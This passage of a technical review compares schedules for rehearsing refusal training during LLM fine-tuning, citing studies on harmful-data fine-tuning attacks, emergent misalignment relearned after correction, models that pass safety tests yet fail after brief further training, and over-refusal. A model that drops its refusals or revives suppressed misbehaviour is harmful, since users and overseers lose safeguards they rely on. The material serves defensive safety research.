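L_data is the ordinary loss on whichever data the model is currently learning, w_switch is a copy of the weights from the last switch between safety and task data, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the weights from moving far from w_switch during each stretch of safety or task training. Huang and colleagues added it because they suspected that long stretches of task training were pulling the model too far from weights that worked for both kinds of data.

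A moderation model checked the answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts. The harmful score in the table is the share of answers it flagged, so the score is close to an attack success rate.

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Alternating blocks | 49.0% | 95.2% |
| Safety examples mixed into the task data | 43.9% | 95.2% |
| Alternating blocks with the penalty (Lisa) | 40.2% | 94.8% |

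The score was about 34% before fine-tuning, so mixing prevented roughly 44% of the damage and alternating blocks only 15%. However, the two methods did not rehearse the same amount of safety data, which weakens the evidence for mixing. The alternating method drew on all 10,000 safety examples and used a tenth of its updates for them. The mixed version used only 1,000, which Huang and colleagues say they chose to keep the computation equal. If they simply added these to the 5,000 task examples, a sixth of the training was rehearsal, and the mixed version had more rehearsal but less variety.

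The retention intervals differed too. Each cycle of the alternating method ends with task data, so the finished model had gone 900 updates without rehearsal. In the mixed version, the last safety example would normally have come within the final few updates. The 5.1-point difference could therefore come from the retention interval, the amount of rehearsal or the mixing itself.

Mixing also didn't win on every task. The table gives harmful scores for Mistral-7B, again with 10% harmful examples in the customer's data.

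| Customer's task | Alternating blocks | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 45.9% | 43.9% |
| Sorting news stories by topic | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| School mathematics | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Following general instructions | 37.4% | 37.5% |

Alternating blocks also scored about one point higher than mixing on school mathematics with the two other models tested. A one-point difference may be chance, since two runs of the alternating method with the same settings scored 48.4% and 49.0% on the sentiment task. But the results for sentiment and news suggest that mixing has an advantage on some tasks, and the mathematics results show that this advantage isn't general.

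Most of Lisa's success comes from the penalty, so it is not evidence for blocks either. Adding the penalty to the alternating method lowered the harmful score by 8.8 points. Using the penalty without any safety examples lowered it further, to 32.3%, but task accuracy dropped to 87.3%. So the safety stretches mainly allowed the model to learn the task while the penalty held it close to its earlier weights. In FOREVER's tests, which did not measure safety, the weight penalty also mattered more than the pattern of gaps.

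Huang and colleagues also varied the share of safety updates in each 1,000-update cycle. Without the penalty, the harmful score fell from 48.4% with 100 safety and 900 task updates per cycle to 46.0% with 500 of each and 37.3% with 900 safety and 100 task updates. Because the share of training spent on safety changed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of block length. A test of block length would keep that share at a tenth and compare cycles of 100 safety and 900 task updates with cycles of 10 and 90, or 1 and 9.

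These results also provide little evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data. When the sentiment data contained no harmful examples, fine-tuning without rehearsal barely changed the harmful score, which ended at 34.6%. The score was 33.8% for the mixed version, 34.3% for alternating blocks and 34.9% for Lisa. A better test would repeat the comparison with harmless data that erodes refusal, such as Alpaca.

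### When separate rehearsal can beat mixing

In theory, mixing has a drawback when the old and new tasks conflict. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, compared two strategies in a linear model with more weights than training examples. Concurrent rehearsal trains on new and stored examples together until the model fits them all. Sequential rehearsal fits the new examples first, then returns to each old task in turn. If safety is the only old task, this means doing safety training after training on the new task.

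For two tasks, they proved that concurrent rehearsal causes more forgetting exactly when:

(ξ₁‖w₁* − w₂*‖² + ξ₂σ²) / ‖w₁*‖² > 1

Here w₁* and w₂* are the weights that would give the right answers for the old and new tasks, and σ is the noise level in the training answers. The positive constants ξ₁ and ξ₂ depend on the numbers of weights and examples. The further apart w₁* and w₂* are, the more likely sequential rehearsal is to work better. A similar condition holds for the model's average error on both tasks. In simulations with five tasks, concurrent rehearsal was better for similar tasks, and sequential rehearsal was better once the tasks differed enough.

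An example with two weights shows how fitting old and new prompts together can do harm. Suppose an old prompt has inputs (1, 0) and should score 1, while a new one has inputs (1, 0.1) and should score 0. The only weights that fit both are (1, −10). A model that starts at (1, 0) must change its second weight by 10, which could badly disrupt its answers to other prompts. If the model instead fits the new prompt and then returns to the old one, it ends at about (1, −0.1), close to where it started. But the new prompt now scores 0.99, so the model has lost almost everything it learned from that prompt.

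This extreme case also shows why the result doesn't transfer directly to look-alikes. A model needs to distinguish two prompts that have nearly the same inputs but opposite answers, and doing so may require a large weight change. Deng and colleagues' model also trains until it fits each set of examples perfectly, whereas a fine-tuning run normally stops earlier. In their theory, forgetting disappears under both strategies as the number of weights grows without limit, so the choice may matter less for large models.

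They then tested a hybrid method on image classifiers. Before each new task, the program compares the new task's gradient with that of each old task. It mixes stored images from most old tasks into the new training but can save the least similar old task for a separate block at the end. In some versions, they also distorted the images in one task to make the tasks less alike. The table gives average accuracy over five tasks. The figures for accuracy right after learning are calculated from the reported final accuracy and forgetting.

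| Images | Final, all mixed | Final, hybrid | Right after learning, all mixed | Right after learning, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 69.9% | 80.1% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100, one task distorted | 62.3% | 64.3% | 76.2% | 71.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 61.1% | 63.3% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| TinyImageNet, one task distorted | 52.7% | 55.1% | 64.9% | 56.6% |

The hybrid method always led in final accuracy, and its lead grew slightly when one task was less like the others. But it learned each new task less well at first, especially with distorted images. On TinyImageNet, the distortion increased its advantage in forgetting from 3.7 points to 13.3, but its lead in final accuracy only from 2.2 points to 2.4. As in the one-number memory, retaining old tasks better partly meant learning the new one less well.

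The hybrid method also ends on old examples, so recency could explain part of its lead. Still, the theory suggests that it would be useful to compute the cosine similarity between the safety and task gradients (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) before the run. If Deng and colleagues' result extends to refusal, saving some safety examples for the end should help most when this value is strongly negative, provided the learning rate is still high enough then.

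### Learning conflicting tasks at different times

Mixing can also cause over-refusal if it leads a model to handle two tasks with the same internal mechanism. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small, two-layer versions of the transformer networks used in language models. Each transformer had to infer from four short strings with answers whether to copy the first or the last token of a fifth. Some transformers saw the two copying tasks equally often throughout pretraining, while others began with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even mix.

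The researchers then trained each transformer to refuse one of the tasks, with examples of the other task making up 10% of the data. Transformers that had started with the uneven mix rarely refused the wrong task, while those that had always seen an even mix often did, particularly early in the refusal training.

To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. In the transformers with the uneven start, accuracy fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last. In those with an even mix, it fell to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, which suggests that both tasks depended on the same part. Refusal training then built on whichever parts already did the copying, so refusal of one task spread to the other when both used the same parts.

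The comparison has a selection problem. All 100 transformers with the uneven start learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 with an even mix did, and the main over-refusal result uses only those 22. They may not be typical of what even mixing produces when it works reliably. The uneven schedule also never fully separated the tasks and ended with an even mix, so the result is better evidence for changing the proportions gradually than for using blocks.

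A second experiment used invented personal profiles with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". One group of models trained on data in which the share of rule-breaking profiles stayed at 40%, and the other on data in which it rose from 5% to 80%. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on profiles that followed the rules. Afterward, neither group broke the rules much when writing freely. But on prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the models that had first seen mostly rule-following profiles were less likely to break it. An experiment on rehearsal could miss a similar difference if its harmful prompts were too easy to refuse.

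Bruijns and colleagues changed how models acquired abilities in pretraining, before any refusal training, whereas rehearsal is meant to preserve refusals a model has already learned. A chat model has largely learned how to handle harmful requests and harmless look-alikes before a customer fine-tunes it. The case for mixing the two during rehearsal therefore still stands, but the result suggests another schedule to test. The safety examples could begin with mostly helpful answers to look-alikes and move gradually to the usual mix, with the same total number of each kind. If separate machinery for handling the two matters and fine-tuning can still create it, this schedule should lead to less over-refusal than constant mixing at the same attack success rate.

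## Rehearsing first, rehearsing last, and relearning

One option is to rehearse last, finishing the task training and letting refusal weaken before training on safety examples. This gives the shortest retention interval, and in the one-number memory it left refusal strongest at the end of the run. But relearning must be quick, because a long repair would use a lot of computing time and might erase the new skill.

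Rehearsing early makes sense only if the early examples have an effect that lasts through the task training. Experiments on relearning have found such an effect, but it appears mainly as faster relearning once safety training resumes.

### How little it takes to restore refusal

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. After ten epochs, the share of harmful prompts it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. They then collected ten harmful instructions, had the original model write refusals to them, and trained the damaged model on these instructions and refusals for ten epochs. Afterward, it resisted about 99% of harmful prompts. The repair took 100 presentations of safety examples, compared with 1,500 in the running example.

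Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed only one example to repair safety after fine-tuning chat models on ordinary tasks. They trained the models for ten epochs on a refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. They chose this example from 256 candidates, using a search that favored keeping answers to harmful prompts close to the original model's and task answers close to the fine-tuned model's. The table gives attack success after the task training and after the repair.

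| Model | Before fine-tuning | Database queries | School mathematics | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 18.5% → 0.0% | 7.6% → 0.0% | 30.9% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 45.2% → 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 27.0% → 9.7% | 14.5% → 9.1% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

Task scores fell by at most 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues explain the result with gradients. The safety gradient lies mostly in a few directions, and the main ones point almost exactly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. One well-chosen refusal can therefore push the weights in nearly the same direction as a large set would.

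Both repairs were separate runs with their own learning rates, but in the all-last schedule of the running example, the safety examples come when the learning rate is close to zero. A developer who wants to rehearse last would do better to start a new short run than to put the safety examples at the end of the old one.

### Savings, storage and retrieval

Such quick relearning resembles Ebbinghaus's savings, in which a person who cannot recall a list may still relearn it in far fewer repetitions than the first time. In 1992 the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork described this by separating storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something, from retrieval strength, which is how easily the person can recall it now. A childhood phone number may have high storage strength and almost no retrieval strength. In their theory, studying something again adds more storage strength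 when retrieval strength is low.

An attack success rate measures something like retrieval strength, because it depends only on what the model does now. Two models with the same rate could differ greatly in how fast they would relearn to refuse.

Zheng and colleagues put typical safety training at more than 100,000 examples, so if relearning takes 100 presentations, savings are about 99.9%. Comparing this with the 58% that Ebbinghaus measured after 20 minutes is misleading, because refusing is easy to learn even without a memory of it, as Zbib and colleagues' runs on refusals alone showed. Measuring savings properly requires comparing models that are equally unsafe now but had different amounts of safety training.

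### Relearning from the same starting point

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, made this comparison. (They are not the group behind Lisa.) They used base models, which have had no chat or safety training, and first gave them brief training on Alpaca so that they could follow instructions. The safety experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, then had three stages:

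1. The model trained on safe answers to harmful prompts. Different copies got different numbers of updates.
2. Each copy trained on unsafe answers until its safety rate, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts, was back within half a percentage point of where it had started.
3. Each copy trained on the safe answers again.

Copies that had trained longer in stage 1 became safe faster in stage 3. The same happened when Huang and colleagues replaced safety with a positive or negative tone in movie reviews. They named this the rehearsal priming effect. They kept the learning rate constant within each experiment, so a falling learning rate can't explain the difference.

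They also looked for the trace directly. At the end of stage 2, when every copy was back at its original safety rate, they measured the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to the safe answers from stage 1. The table shows their figures converted to the geometric mean probability per token, averaged over three runs.

| Updates in stage 1 | Typical probability per token of the safe answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.2% |
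| 128 | 31.7% |
| 256 | 33.1% |
| 512 | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | 35.2% |

The copies behaved alike, but their earlier training still affected these probabilities. The gains also diminished quickly. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the first 128 updates accounted for more than two-thirds of the trace left by 1,024.

Part of this trace may have little to do with safety. Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the safe answers, so a copy could assign them higher probability because it had retained Qwen's style. The faster relearning is better evidence, although familiarity with the style might contribute to it too.

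### Why an earlier lesson speeds up the next one

Huang and colleagues derived a formula for how one update changes the probability of a safe answer. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and each token's score responds only to its own error:

ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [(p·q₊ − p·q₋) + (1 − S) Σ q₋² − S Σ q₊²]

S is the probability of a safe answer, and η is the learning rate. The list q₊ gives each possible answer's probability given that the answer is safe, and q₋ does the same for unsafe answers. The list p gives each answer's share of the training data. The full theorem sums similar terms over all the tokens of an answer and includes a matrix that measures how strongly training on one text affects the output for another.

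The researchers call the difference p·q₊ − p·q₋ the driving force. It is large when the training data resemble the model's own safe answers more than its unsafe ones. The remaining terms in the brackets form the rebound force, which lowers S when the model's safe answers are concentrated on a few wordings and raises S when its unsafe answers are.

Suppose two equally unsafe models, each with S at 0.5, can refuse in two wordings, A and B, or comply with answer C. The first has no earlier safety training and splits its refusals evenly between A and B. The second once trained on A and uses it for 90% of its refusals. If both now train on A, the formula gives an increase in S of 0.188η for the first model and 0.248η for the second. The second model relearns about a third faster because it is already more likely to use A when it refuses.

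The factor S(1 − S) also matters for timing. It is 0.25 when S is 0.5 but about 0.01 when S is 0.99, so if the bracketed term is the same, a safety example changes the model about 1/25 as much at the higher value. This agrees with the earlier point that rehearsal teaches little while the model still refuses reliably. But the factor applies equally to task updates that weaken refusal, so it isn't by itself a reason to delay rehearsal.

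The rebound force implies that some refusals should last longer than others. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of refusals to the same harmful prompts, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on unsafe answers or on Alpaca. The models started with equal safety rates, but those trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster in both cases. A developer who rehearses with one stock refusal may therefore get a good safety score at release and a poor one after a customer fine-tunes the model.

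### Relearning bad behavior

The same process can bring harmful behavior back. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Huang and colleagues trained models on incorrect or harmful advice, corrected them with good advice, and then returned to the bad advice. The broad misbehavior came back within a few updates, and it came back faster in models that were first trained on the bad advice for longer. This test used only 44 prompts, so its measurements are noisier than those for safety.

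If a company that sells fine-tuning relies on safety training at the end, that training might suppress, but not remove, what the model learned from any harmful examples in a customer's data. The model could then pass a safety test but fail it after very little further training.

### What the priming effect implies for timing

In the running example, the developer's original safety training corresponds to stage 1 of this experiment, the task data to stage 2, and rehearsal at the end to stage 3. The model therefore has its head start before fine-tuning begins. If it has seen 100,000 safety examples, another 94 safety updates at the start of the run would probably add little to the trace, especially since the measured gains diminish quickly. On this reading, savings favor rehearsing last.

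Early rehearsal could matter more for behavior that the original training didn't cover. Suppose a bank wants its model to decline requests for personal investment advice, which most chat models answer. Examples of this refusal at the start of fine-tuning would introduce the behavior to the model, and they might make a later block of the same examples more effective.

Huang and colleagues varied the amount of early training, though, without reducing later training to compensate. With a fixed rehearsal budget, each early presentation means one fewer later. In stage 2, they also trained models on unsafe answers to harmful prompts, which oppose refusal much more directly than recipes or programming exercises do. Their theory covers supervised training on limited data, and its forces are too complex to measure in a real language model. The experiments therefore show that models behave as the theory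 predicts, but they do not confirm the mechanism.

### Forgetting that leaves the knowledge intact

Zheng and colleagues use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases in which a model performs worse on a task but keeps the knowledge it needs for it. They distinguish that knowledge from task alignment, the model's ability to apply it to the task. The loss of refusal after fine-tuning fits this description, since the models Cao and colleagues studied still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones internally.

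To test the idea on facts, they trained a small language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. At various points, the researchers trained a copy of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would fail this test, because the training half didn't contain the answers to the other half. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% over those 150 updates and was still 96% at the end.

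This experiment allows a rough comparison between mixing and rehearsing last. When the researchers mixed half of the old data into the training on new people, final accuracy on the old questions was 81%. Training on half of the old questions afterward gave the 96% just mentioned. But that recovery test measured only the old questions, so it doesn't show how many of the new facts the model kept. With mixing, the model answered 99.9% of the new questions correctly. Mixing in a fifth of the old data didn't prevent the initial drop, though. The model lost its ability to answer old questions and regained it later in the run.

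Lost knowledge can become accessible again without rehearsal. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as hometown, each group's answers came from a separate list. They then trained the model on facts about new people, with all the answers taken from group B's lists. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both groups' lists, recall of group A's facts declined slowly without collapsing first.

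The researchers think the collapse and the lasting loss have different causes. Early in training, every new example favors answers from group B's list, so the updates shift the model's internal representations of all the facts in the same direction. Group B's answers then outscore group A's, although the representations of individual facts remain distinct. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift starts to interfere, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting loss. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

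If refusal behaved this way, early rehearsal would be partly wasted on damage that would repair itself. Such recovery seems unlikely with most task data. Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model. Its recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, such as an invented person's employer, but not when they concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. The shared shift kept helping the model guess, so training never reversed it. Ordinary task data is probably more like the product facts, because its prompts also reveal a lot about their answers. Attack success in the runs Cao and colleagues tracked was also still well above its starting level after 200 updates.

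The distinction is still useful for choosing when to test. A sharp early rise in attack success may be mostly a shift shared across refusals, which a few safety examples can reverse at any point. Slow erosion of particular refusals would be harder to repair with so few examples, because each refusal has changed in its own way. Nobody has yet measured how much of the damage is of each type.

### Safety training afterward or mixed in

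The choice between repairing safety afterward and mixing it in has come up recently in models that handle images. Developers often build these models by fine-tuning a language model on pictures and text, which can weaken its refusals. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, one such model, complied with 26.5% of unsafe text prompts in one test, compared with 9.5% for its language model before the image training. Removing the harmful examples they could find in the training data reduced the figure only to 22.5%.

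They therefore built VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers. Harmless images come with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they trained a finished model on VLGuard, and in mixed fine-tuning, they added VLGuard to the original training data. Both made models much safer with little loss of helpfulness. But post-hoc fine-tuning also needed some ordinary helpful examples to keep the model from refusing too much, while mixed fine-tuning already had them in the original training data.

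Zhang and colleagues' repair is a more recent post-hoc method for text models, which they compared with Lisa's alternating blocks. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on database queries.

| Version | Attack success | Database queries | General knowledge | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 14.9 | 45.8 | 7.16 |
| Task training only | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 | 7.15 |
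| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6 | 6.80 |
| One safety example afterward | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8 | 7.16 |

Rehearsing last looks clearly better here on both safety and task skill, but the methods differ in more than timing. Lisa's weight penalty can limit how well the model learns the task, and each Lisa cycle ends with task data. Zhang and colleagues also selected their example with great care. A comparison of timing alone would present that example ten times during task training instead of afterward, at the same learning rate.

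In FOREVER's tests on a long series of tasks, replaying only at the end of each task did worse overall than replaying at growing intervals. None of these tests measured safety. Replaying at the end may work better when there is only one task, because in a series more task training follows each replay.

### The costs of repairing late

Late safety training need not reduce task skill. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, task scores fell by no more than 0.3 points. Unlike the one-number memory, a language model can be both safe and good at the task, and repairing its safety with ten presentations leaves most of the task training intact.

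Over-refusal is harder to assess. In all nine cases in the earlier table, attack success was lower after the repair than before any fine-tuning. The models may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or more cautious in general. The stable conversation score shows that they don't refuse everything, but the general tests of knowledge and conversation contain few harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that had started refusing such requests, such as how to kill a Python process, could still score well.

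Zhang and colleagues also used only a refusal in their repair, but they avoided the blanket refusal that Zbib and colleagues saw. Zhang and colleagues' search may have helped, because it penalized examples that changed the model's answers to task prompts. A developer without such a search should include helpful answers in the final block, as Zong and colleagues did.

A late repair also has to last through the next customer's fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested their models right after the repair, before any further training. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the protection could fade quickly, since even fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened their models' safety, and refusals with a single wording faded fastest. But Huang and colleagues' models had only just learned to refuse, while Zhang and colleagues' repair revived refusals from much longer safety training, which may hold up better.

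How much this matters depends on who controls the weights. A company that sells fine-tuning can repeat the repair after every customer's run, and Zhang and colleagues' version takes only a minute or two on one graphics processor. Someone who publishes the weights can't repair the copies other people fine-tune, so it matters much more that the original rehearsal lasts.

### Starting early in pretraining

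The most direct test of early exposure comes from pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers started with only safe text and added safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. This material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Another model saw only safe text throughout.

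In one version, the researchers also inserted a special marker into harmful text. This allowed them to generate answers more safely with SafeBeam, which develops ten candidate answers at once and drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the marker. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success.

| When tested | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
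| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on school mathematics | 20% | 0% |

The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, the stage most like a customer's run. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% worked better than starting immediately. The researchers suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn safety as more than a shallow habit. SafeBeam may benefit from an immediate start because it relies on a strong link between the marker and harmful content, which longer exposure strengthens.

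An earlier start also meant more safety material, since starting at 0%, 20% and 60% left 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens of training in which it could appear. Amount alone can't explain why the 20% start beat the 0% start, because the 20% model had a fifth less of this training. But it might explain why the 20% start beat the 60% start after the mathematics training, because the 20% model had twice as much.

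Early starts did not make the models less capable. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%, compared with 36.1% for the model without safety material. Models that started at 0% or 20% were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests with ordinary sampling, but early starts led to slightly more refusals with SafeBeam.

In all of these schedules, the safety material continued to the end of pretraining, so none of them resembles rehearsing first and then stopping. The study compares long exposure with shorter exposure that begins later. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro varied what came last and found that safety text protected refusal only when it appeared in the final stretch of pretraining. Together, the two studies support including safety material at the end, and perhaps starting well before then, but they don't support early exposure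 alone.

The advantage of a 20% start may not carry over to fine-tuning either. A chat model already has general language ability when fine-tuning begins, so the suggested reason for waiting doesn't apply. Unlike a model at the start of pretraining, it also has refusals to lose, and they erode fastest in the first updates.

### Moving data between stages

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, come closer to a comparison with a fixed budget, though they did not study safety. They trained models with 150 million parameters on a total of 4 billion tokens. Most of this was general web text, and a fixed stock of 4 million tokens came from a target subject: mathematics, code or following instructions. They divided training into two stages and varied two quantities:

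- α, the share of the target data saved for the second stage
- ρ, the share of the second stage spent on general text

Ordinary fine-tuning puts all the target data at the end and mixes in nothing else, so α is 1 and ρ is 0. For mathematics and instructions, this schedule had the highest loss on new text from the target subject of all those the researchers tried. Mixing general text into the second stage helped as much as having 1.5 to 2.1 times the target data. Also moving some of the target data to the first stage raised the largest gain to the equivalent of 4.8 times the target data, though the move added nothing for code. Mixing in general text mattered less when the model had seen much of the target data early.

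If the target data stands in for safety examples, ordinary fine-tuning in this experiment corresponds to the all-last schedule. The result then suggests that a developer should spread the safety examples out, or at least mix task data into the final block. But the models in the experiment were learning the target subject for the first time, whereas a chat model that has lost its refusals is relearning them, which takes far fewer examples. The finding therefore applies best to new kinds of refusal, such as the bank's.

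Safety examples can also take the place of the general text, since both represent what the model learned earlier. The result then suggests how rehearsing safety examples might affect learning the new task. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B models on navigating websites and on Basque, and mixing in general data improved results on the new task by up to 4.5% and 2%, respectively. One reason may be that mixing slightly reduces an instability in the first few updates. If so, that favors mixing from the start of a run, but refusals are much narrower than general text and may not have the same benefit. Mixing also lengthens training. If a quarter of the updates go to earlier material, the run needs a third more updates to cover the same task data.

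Pretraining results are only indirect evidence about when to rehearse during fine-tuning. Models in those studies were learning language over billions of tokens, while in the running example, a model that can already refuse receives 1,032 updates. A more relevant test would compare the all-last schedule with one that moves half of the safety examples to the start. Both schedules should give the final safety block its own learning rate.

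Based on the work on relearning, the two schedules should differ little for familiar harms, because even half of the final block is far larger than the repairs that have worked. For a new kind of refusal, the early block should help if some trace of it survives the task training. The attack success rate might not reveal that trace, so the experimenter should also fine-tune both models further, then count how many safety updates each needs to return to its earlier rate.

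## Rehearsing when forgetting is detected

Adaptive rehearsal measures what the model has forgotten during fine-tuning and rehearses when the forgetting passes some limit, which a schedule fixed before the run can't do. People do something similar when they test themselves with flashcards and soon return to the ones they missed. The hypothesis for fine-tuning is that the same amount of rehearsal preserves refusal better when its timing depends on the model's errors.

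### Tests that strengthen memory

A memory test shows what a person has forgotten, but it also changes the memory. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages. The students then reread one passage and wrote down all they could remember of the other, without feedback. The table gives the share of each passage they recalled on a later test.

| Time of the later test | Passage read twice | Passage read once, then recalled |
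|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

In a second experiment, some students read a passage for four periods, while others read it for one period and then took three tests. A week later, the tested students recalled 61% of the passage and the rereaders 40%, although the rereaders had read it about 14 times and the tested students between three and four times. The rereaders had also been the most confident that they would remember it.

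Psychologists call this the testing effect. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* describes it as robust, with typical effect sizes of 0.50 to 0.63 standard deviations. But it doesn't hold for all material. In one experiment in *The Testing Effect for Visual Materials Depends on Preexisting Knowledge*, people remembered squiggles better on a delayed test if they had studied them again than if they had tried to retrieve them.

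Evaluating a language model doesn't change its weights, so testing alone does nothing to preserve refusal. The tests used in adaptive rehearsal are therefore worth running only if they improve its timing enough to justify the added work. However, a developer can test the same model after every update without disturbing what the test measures, which psychologists can't do with a person.

### A flashcard rule

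Flashcard programs combine testing with growing gaps. Wozniak (1990), in *Optimization of Learning*, a master's thesis, describes an influential rule called SuperMemo-2. The learner grades each answer from 0 (no memory at all) to 5 (perfect), and the program sets the next gap as follows:

- The first gap is one day and the second is six days. Each later gap is the previous one multiplied by the item's ease, *E*, and rounded up.
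- Ease starts at 2.5. After a grade of *q*, it becomes E + 0.1 − (5 − q)(0.08 + 0.02(5 − q)), but never less than 1.3. A grade of 5 therefore adds 0.1, a 4 changes nothing and a 3 subtracts 0.14.
- After a grade below 3, the gaps start again from one day and the ease stays the same.

The table shows the rule applied to one vocabulary card. It leaves out the extra same-day practice that Wozniak prescribed for grades below 4.

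| Day | Grade | Ease afterward | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first study | 2.50 | 1 day |
| 1 | 4 | 2.50 | 6 days |
| 7 | 3 | 2.36 | 15 days |
| 22 | 3 | 2.22 | 34 days |
| 56 | 1 | 2.22 | 1 day |
| 57 | 4 | 2.22 | 6 days |
| 63 | 4 | 2.22 | 14 days |

A card with a grade of 4 every time would have gaps of 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 days.

Wozniak found the rule by trial and error. In his first year of using it, he memorized 10,255 items by studying 41 minutes a day and could recall about 89% of them. That shows the rule is practical, but not that its numbers are the best ones for people. There is also no obvious reason why they should suit a network, where the gaps between rehearsals are measured in updates instead of days.

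### The same rule for training examples

In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied SuperMemo-2 to language models in a method called Spaced Repetition Training. They wanted to update models with recent text without erasing older knowledge. They did not measure safety.

A model can't grade its own recall, so the program computes a grade from the example's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 2%. A perplexity below 50 gets a grade of 5, and one of 5,000 or more gets a 0. The program reserves a fifth of each batch for old examples that are due for review and fills the rest with new examples that are due.

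The researchers trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on recent changes to Wikipedia. They then asked it 500 multiple-choice questions about the older text and 500 about the newer text.

| Version | Old knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| No replay | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Uniform replay (old examples chosen at random) | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| Replay of the hardest examples | 27.4% | 38.8% |
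| Spaced Repetition Training | 49.0% | about 20% |

The scheduler preserved far more old knowledge than the other methods. Choosing the hardest examples, which also uses perplexity but has no intervals, preserved little more of it than uniform replay. But the model learned much more new knowledge with this method, so its average over both sets of questions was 33.1%, close to the scheduler's 34.6%.

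The scheduler also chooses the new examples, which fill four-fifths of each batch. Its advantage over uniform replay could therefore come from how it orders the new examples rather than how it schedules the old ones. Testing a version that schedules only the old examples would separate the two effects.

Another problem is that the model trained without replay scored 11.7% on old knowledge, below the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. Forgetting alone can't explain this. The model must often have favored wrong options or failed to give a usable answer. Part of the scheduler's benefit may be that the model could still answer multiple-choice questions properly.

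The effect of the replay share is also strange. Accuracy on old knowledge was 49.6% with 20% old examples, but only 23.4% with 35% and 27.4% with 95%. Atreya and colleagues suggest that a large share of old examples leaves too little room for new ones, but that doesn't explain why rehearsing more old text would halve accuracy on old knowledge. A simpler explanation would be that the 20% run was unusually good.

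With the larger Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scheduler beat uniform replay on old knowledge by only 5.4 points. But uniform replay appeared to sharply reduce the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 77.6% before the update, 76.7% with the scheduler, 38.8% with no replay and 6.8% with uniform replay. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, uniform replay scored about the same as no replay (50.0% and 51.4%). GSM8K requires a written solution, so the uniform-replay run may have damaged the model's ability to finish an answer in the expected form. Each GSM8K figure comes from a single training run, so without more runs the result is not a good reason to avoid uniform replay.

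### Did examples repeat often enough?

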